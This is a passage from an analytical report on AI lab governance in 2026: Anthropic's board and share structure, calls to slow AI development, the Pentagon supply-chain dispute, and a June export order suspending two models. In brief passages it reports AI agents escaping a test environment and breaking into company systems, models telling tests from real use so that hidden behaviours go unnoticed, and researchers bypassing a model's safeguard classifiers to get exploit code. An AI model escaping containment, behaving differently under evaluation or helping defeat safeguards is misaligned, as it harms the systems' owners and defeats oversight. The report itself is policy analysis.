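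By October 2026 the trust was entitled to fill four of seven board seats but had filled only three, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out. With six directors sitting, the trust's appointees could lose a tied vote, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote. The rules changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, but vacancies still matter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the securities filing for the sale, promises the trust's directors a majority of the "authorized" seats, which include vacant ones.

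The trust can also lose its powers. Under what Anthropic calls failsafe provisions, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The full trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check exactly how this works.

The listing also gave Amodei and his six co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. They hold these votes through a company that owns a single Class F share. Buyers on the stock market get Class A shares with one vote each, so even voting together they could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. Employees have a separate class of shares that carry votes only on limited matters.

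In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October version of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. If he is right, the trust is weakest while the founders are united, and most useful as a plan for their succession. He also doubts that the trustees will act as a safety body, because they look to him more like people chosen for good corporate governance.

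### What investors get in place of votes

Anthropic's largest partners have little formal say. According to the filing, "strategic business partners" are the main holders of Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%.

Google and Broadcom have influence over Anthropic through money. Rijo found in the same documents that Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on Anthropic's meeting revenue targets. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers $42 billion of loans toward the rent on its chips, at 9% interest that Anthropic can add to the debt. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Broadcom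 also bought about $1 billion of shares at the listing and Google bought about $10 billion. Some of the companies that could withhold Anthropic's compute are therefore also its creditors and shareholders.

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute, mostly in future years, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, so the company needs to keep growing very quickly to pay for them. A trustee who wanted to delay a major model for six months would have to consider whether Anthropic could still pay its bills.

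Anthropic's directors could probably refuse a risky release for a while because the company has so much cash. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand in October, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale. However, The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions.

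### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Its founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answers to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes because their shares carry ten votes each.

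An owner can abandon a company's public mission if nobody else has the power to protect it. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a public purpose in its legal charter, and dropped that status in 2024 without announcing it. SpaceX, where Musk holds most of the votes, has owned xAI since February 2026.

| Developer | Who chooses the board | Who could stop a release | Who could change the arrangement |
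|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | Managers, the board, or the foundation's safety committee | The foundation and company, within the conditions set by two states |
| Anthropic | The trust elects a majority; the founders' votes decide the rest | Managers or the board; the trust only by replacing directors | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, chiefly Page and Brin | Managers or Alphabet's board | Page and Brin |
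| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, chiefly Musk | Musk or SpaceX's board | Musk |

Ordinary ownership makes it clear who is responsible. Alphabet can also pay for AI out of its advertising business, so it could afford to hold back a model more easily than a company that sells little else. But if Pichai or Musk wanted to release a model that their own staff thought unsafe, no board member would have a separate duty to the public to refuse.

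### Whether the mission structures hold

The best evidence for these structures is the plan that OpenAI gave up. Two attorneys general could bargain over the company's future only because a charity controlled it, and they would have had no such power over Alphabet. The legal form also protects directors who turn down profit for the sake of the mission. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That is his own account, but a chief executive whom outside shareholders can't remove is freer to make such choices.

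Hardly anyone can force a public benefit corporation to pursue its public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue directors for failing to balance profit against that purpose. People harmed by a model cannot sue on that ground. ABC News reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Anthropic's filing leaves the company "wiggle room", and expects pressure for profits to test its mission. Obsolete argues that OpenAI's nonprofit had stronger control before 2025, when in theory no profit motive affected its decisions.

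Both sides can be right because they describe different kinds of decision. A restructuring takes months, produces documents and needs official consent, so lawyers have time to challenge it under the company's charter. A model release can happen in a week, and the people who know most about the model are employees who own shares. The protections have worked best on slow decisions. There is much less evidence about fast ones, and the events of 2023 are not encouraging.

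### "We must slow the pace"

In the summer of 2026, people inside the companies began to argue publicly that decisions were coming too fast. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The employees wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, took this as a sign of agreement at the industry's highest levels.

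Days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the building of the next generation of AI. The second was that AI agents OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as an employee, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

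Murphy (2026) reported on September 12, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, that Altman and Musk backed the call. Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details needed work. The heads of four rival laboratories had thus accepted that progress was too fast, but none announced that he would slow down alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back. If the laboratories are in that position, a promise to slow down won't hold without penalties, because each would gain by breaking it. If the leaders mean what they wrote, the problem is easier, because each would slow down if he could be sure that the others would too. Outside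 evaluators can provide that assurance but can't impose penalties. Some coordination between competitors might also break competition law, which is partly why Amodei wants governments involved.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks why the company winning it should set the terms. Anthropic's filing the following month gave his objection some support. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. Amodei had just said that this same process should be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

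By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. In his second essay, Amodei also asked for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called this a step in the right direction. He argued, though, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China allows for much less than that without an international agreement.

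### Three questions for a laboratory

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) turns this debate into questions that a company can answer without waiting for its rivals. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested under observation. A company may also admit that it has never stopped anything.

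OpenAI comes closest on the first question, because its safety committee has a written power to halt releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues would still want to know which individual is responsible for each decision and how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. They consider that count more informative than the number of releases halted, since frequent halts may mean either that supervisors are alert or that earlier checks are poor. The count would also help settle Weissman's complaint. If a foundation never overrules its company, it may be powerless, or the company may be avoiding plans it expects the foundation to reject. Outsiders can't tell which without a record of challenges.

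Rosenbacke and colleagues could not find an AI laboratory that had said who outside the company can stop anything it does. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, can issue orders when questions are not enough, and can freeze a product. An evaluator with only a desk at the company and a right to publish lacks that independence and those powers. Even a supervisor who has them may hesitate to act. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

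Their third question is about time. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish how long it took to build a system and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule for what the team must finish before the next step begins. A long review can still be a bad one, and a company that records both times can adjust them. The rule matters more than the times because it would show whether a laboratory had started training a new model before it understood what went wrong with the last.

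Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in the remedy. They also acknowledge its weakness. A laboratory can publish its answers next week, but giving anyone the power to stop it requires a contract. That contract is least likely to hold when the decision at stake is worth years of work, because the company could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They therefore expect durable oversight of the most powerful systems to require a law.

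## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who sets the terms of military use

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused, and the department excluded the company from its supply chain. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully.

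### The two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

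In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause that would let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He objected to surveillance because the law was not written with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements, which AI could turn into profiles of almost everyone.

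On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Department spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides were therefore arguing more about who would decide on such uses than about any planned operation.

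Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

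### What the ban covered

In a social media post the next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it, such as Defense, had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies blocked Claude immediately. The formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was narrower and excluded the company from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. The government had never before designated an American company this way, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

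The broadest version of the ban lasted about four weeks. On March 26 Judge Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders, along with a designation under one law. A second designation, under another law, stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined on April 8 to suspend it. Defence contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported, but civilian agencies could use them again. According to press reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, itself part of the Defense Department, was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model that spring.

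Anthropic was more worried about its other customers than about the $200 million agreement. By the third quarter of 2026 it was taking in that much in a little over a day. More than a hundred businesses asked it what the designation meant for them, and Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A smaller developer that earned most of its income from government work might not have been able to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

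### Two laws and two courts

The first designation relied on section 3252, which Congress wrote after worrying in 2010 about attacks through global technology suppliers. The section covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers similar risks from "any person". *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company challenging an exclusion under the 2018 act goes directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9.

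In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech, and its lawyers argued that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused silently.

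Lin rejected that argument. The limits had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for classified work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation, had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. The government took the continuing talks as proof that the dispute was not about speech. Lin thought they showed that officials did not really fear sabotage. She also ruled that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting, and that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk.

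The technical evidence partly supported Anthropic. Michael had warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic cannot alter, shut down or look into a model once it is running on the military's systems. The government's lawyers backed away from that claim and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly train its own policies into a model before delivering it, which is harder to disprove. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before use, which helps. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which suggests that these tests could miss a hidden behaviour.

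Judge Gregory Katsas raised this worry when the D.C. Circuit heard the other case in May. Even without a kill switch, he said, "The model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On September 25 he and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the second designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that they found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk under the 2018 act. The majority thus accepted that a developer's influence over its own model can be a security risk.

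The different laws explain only part of the disagreement. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had told the D.C. Circuit in early September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions". But Anthropic had argued retaliation in both courts, and the majority found no breach of the Constitution. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility.

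The judges differed most over how much evidence an official needs before distrusting a supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so only the government's distrust of the company set Anthropic apart. Lin wanted a concrete reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. Katsas and Rao largely left that judgement to Hegseth.

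Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk, which she evidently thought did not cover Anthropic. In May she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", Whitford (2026) reported.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warned that the decision widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive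 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and the designation remains in force in the meantime.

### Who should decide

Hegseth argued on democratic grounds that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. The other argument was practical. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, and a department with ten AI suppliers might have to work within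 ten sets of limits.

Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He claimed only that a company may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. The developer usually knows best where its model fails, so the buyer can also learn something useful from a refusal.

The argument that such a refusal checks state power is strongest where the law is out of date. A contract for "all lawful uses" allows whatever the law permits at the time, and government lawyers usually interpret the law first, sometimes in secret. A supplier that refuses can make the question public. In this case, 149 former judges, a group of retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed or joined briefs supporting Anthropic.

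Still, one company's refusal is a weak check. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so the government lost a product it valued but kept access to frontier AI. The check also depends on the convictions of whoever runs the company. The public did not choose Anthropic's two limits and could not stop a later chief executive from dropping them or adding worse ones.

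The two principles are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because the department can choose another supplier and Anthropic can keep its terms. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could stop buying, a less intrusive measure. That might not have been enough, because contractors build Claude into products that the military uses. The department therefore had a fair reason to keep Claude out of contractors' work on sensitive systems. But that reason does not justify Hegseth's order that contractors end even unrelated business with Anthropic, and Lin found that section 3252 did not authorise the order. Most companies would have little real freedom to refuse the government's terms if refusing carried a penalty that large.

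Congress could settle the original question by writing limits on both uses into law. Those limits would apply whichever company supplied the model, and voters could hold someone responsible for them.

### From contract terms to nationalisation

A state's mildest way to control a developer is through its purchasing terms. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the American government had proposed, but not adopted, terms like the Pentagon's for all the AI tools it buys as of summer 2026. If every agency adopted them, a developer could keep its limits on use only by giving up the whole federal market. Excluding a developer goes further because it also affects what the developer can sell to contractors. An export order, like the one that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026, can affect customers with no ties to the government.

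The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before others, so the state could use it to compel a developer instead of shutting it out. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. Hegseth threatened to go further and use it to obtain a product on terms that its maker had rejected. He never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide whether the act allows this. Lin thought the threat undermined the designation, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and not a danger to it. A government can consistently worry about depending on a supplier it distrusts, but compelling that supplier to provide more of its product seems a poor way to reduce the dependence.

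The state could also buy shares in a developer or take it over. The Trump administration already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 the president showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI laboratories. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that ownership matters less than who holds a model, who may use it and who can release it.

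The case for a government takeover of an AI laboratory grows stronger as the laboratory's models become more dangerous. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because it can find software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected organisations. The Cairo Review argues that a developer who says a model is too dangerous to sell normally has conceded the central premise behind state control. Military dependence is a second reason for a takeover, since a government that uses a model to choose targets or plan operations will want to be certain that nobody can withdraw it.

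But a government takeover would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution that courts could not settle quickly. The new owner would also have to maintain the contracts for cloud computing, chips and electricity that the laboratories depend on. Researchers could leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. A state-owned laboratory could hardly refuse government demands, which matters if a head of government might use AI to seize power.

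For these reasons, The Cairo Review expects the United States to increase its control in stages. Officials would first require information about new models, then set conditions on training and release, and then bring the laboratories into classified work. They would consider a takeover only if those measures failed or a crisis struck, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a major training run discovered too late. The dispute with Anthropic fits this forecast fairly well. While the government was defending the designation in court, its agencies worked with the company on Mythos, so they got much of what they wanted without taking ownership.

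China's government has more ways to direct its AI companies, so it has less need to own them. It can use security reviews, model registration, state purchasing, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels inside firms. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Anthropic won in court in California, but a Chinese developer that rejected the army's terms would have little chance of doing the same. Still, the government needs engineers who could work elsewhere and companies that are free to experiment. If a takeover drove away the best researchers, the laboratory might fall behind even with priority access to chips. A 2025 law reaffirmed the importance of private firms to the economy, which suggests that officials recognise this risk.

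The American and Chinese governments may each tighten control over their AI companies in response to the other. When American laboratories argue that safety requires the United States to stay ahead of China, the Chinese government has reason to treat them as part of a national-security project and to supervise its own companies more closely. The US government's interventions also give foreign customers a reason to prefer open-weight models, many of them Chinese, because nobody can withdraw them later.

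## The June 2026 order that cut off two Anthropic models

On April 7, 2026, while fighting the Pentagon in court, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. In June the Commerce Department, rather than Anthropic, decided who could use two newer models. It used export law to bar foreigners from them, and customers in every country, including the United States, lost access to both.

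### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic chose a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to selected users before, or instead of, offering it to everyone. It wanted defenders to be able to repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners. Most were large technology and security companies, such as Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and CrowdStrike, but they also included the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

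The criteria became clearer on June 2, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements, and an attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours firms whose software many others use. A regional hospital would probably fail it and have to wait for its suppliers to find and fix the flaws. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools, so the programme's roughly 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of those who would need them. In October it opened a wider scheme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can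 apply.

The government was also involved in the company's choice. In late April the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the compute, but the company denied this, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The June expansion followed several weeks of work with the government and others, and was larger than the one the White House had opposed.

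All eleven named partners have their headquarters in the United States, which European bank supervisors noticed. Organisations with access could see where their systems were weak, but European banks, many of which run on linked systems that are decades old, could not. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reported that Germany's chief banking supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged the European Commission and national governments to ask Anthropic or the American government for access. Around the end of May, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, became the first EU body to be promised access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the American government issued an order that cut off two Anthropic models, which showed that Theurer had been right to think its consent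 might matter.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had few safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and block those that look dangerous. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past the limit would still be some distance from anything harmful. Anyone who defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would have Mythos 5.

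*Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) reports that two days after the release, Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic investor and cloud supplier, warned American officials that the safeguards could fail. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

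The two sides disagree about what happened in the days before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. An official also told Axios that the company had declined to delay the release. But Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. These accounts could all be true if different offices gave different answers. Anthropic had been dealing with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the security agencies.

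Anthropic's engineers began negotiating at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the list covered more than 100 American companies and institutions. The department lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the order in which access was restored.

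| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| July 1 | The public | Approved American organisations, with wider access still under discussion with the government |

Anthropic did not regain full control over who uses Mythos 5. In the June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed. According to Bove (2026), he wrote after the order was lifted that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Other developers could not learn from that statement how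 to avoid a similar order.

### What the government feared

Lutnick's first letter justified the order by citing a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the letter. After the researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon".

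Anthropic replied that the report described routine defensive work. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the one demonstration of an attack. If these tests are right, a Chinese intelligence service did not need Fable for this. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. It also reports that the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

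Officials could still reasonably worry that the next bypass would be more serious. Anthropic distinguishes minor bypasses from a "universal" one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody had found a universal bypass in Fable 5, but the company admits that somebody probably will, since no developer knows how to make a model completely resistant. Both sides knew the safeguards were imperfect but disagreed about how serious a failure should be before the government recalls a product.

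*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests for deciding whether to restrict a model. Under an incremental-risk test, officials restrict a model only if it lets adversaries do something they could not already do with other tools. Under a capability test, officials restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if rivals have it too. The first test keeps restrictions rare, but officials need detailed, current knowledge of the world's models to apply it. The second is easier to administer and guards against acting too late, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, but it would cover nearly every frontier model.

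Neither test explains the June order on the public evidence. Under the incremental-risk test, Anthropic's results suggest that officials should not have restricted Fable. Under the capability test, they should have restricted GPT-5.5 as well, but they reportedly had no plans to. The Pentagon's earlier designation made it easy to suspect that the administration was singling Anthropic out. A report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos may also explain the order, but Hoefer notes that the report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

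The settlement gave the government more in future access than in immediate security. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The classifier does little to hinder attackers if other models offer the same help. Although no statute required it, Anthropic also promised designated government testers expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and a share of its compute for government research.

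The company also began drafting a common scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. With such a scale, both sides could have argued about specific criteria instead of the word "jailbreak". As drafted, however, it guides how developers respond but does not specify when officials may restrict a model.

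### A letter in place of a rule

The Commerce Department normally sets export limits by publishing a rule. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Confidentiality makes sense when officials suspect a specific buyer and do not want to warn it. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and sent some to Nvidia as recently as 2025. They often come before public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

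The June letter cited two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. This provision was written for countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

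Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the 2018 act. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria, and whether open-weight models had the same abilities. Users had no way of knowing the answers, since they learned of the order only because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg later published the letter.

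Lawyers argued most about whether using a model is an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had long treated such remote use as outside its rules, and said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as a release.

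Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that a foreign laboratory could distill a model, asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers to gain some of the same abilities. The essay finds a close parallel in ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on release to foreigners exempt that version. If the possibility of slow, laborious copying does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

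Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government had a plausible but unsettled case. A model's answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a restricted item, such as software for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would support a total ban only if the filters could not block them. The law fits model weights better, because they are the technology itself. A control limited to weights would not have affected ordinary users, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but it would have shut out foreign researchers at the company who might have helped fix the flaw.

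Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation, but the company's own record is less clear. In its dispute with the Pentagon, it won a preliminary ruling from Judge Lin seventeen days after filing suit, about as long as the June talks took. Part of that dispute was still in court in November. A settlement restored the models, which have stayed available so far, but the government could still use its reading of export law in another letter.

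Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set by statute. Amodei had called for such a power days earlier. A statute could set out what the June letter lacked: how dangerous a model must be before officials can block it, how much evidence they need, and how long a developer has to respond before they cut off its customers.

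### Customers and allies abroad

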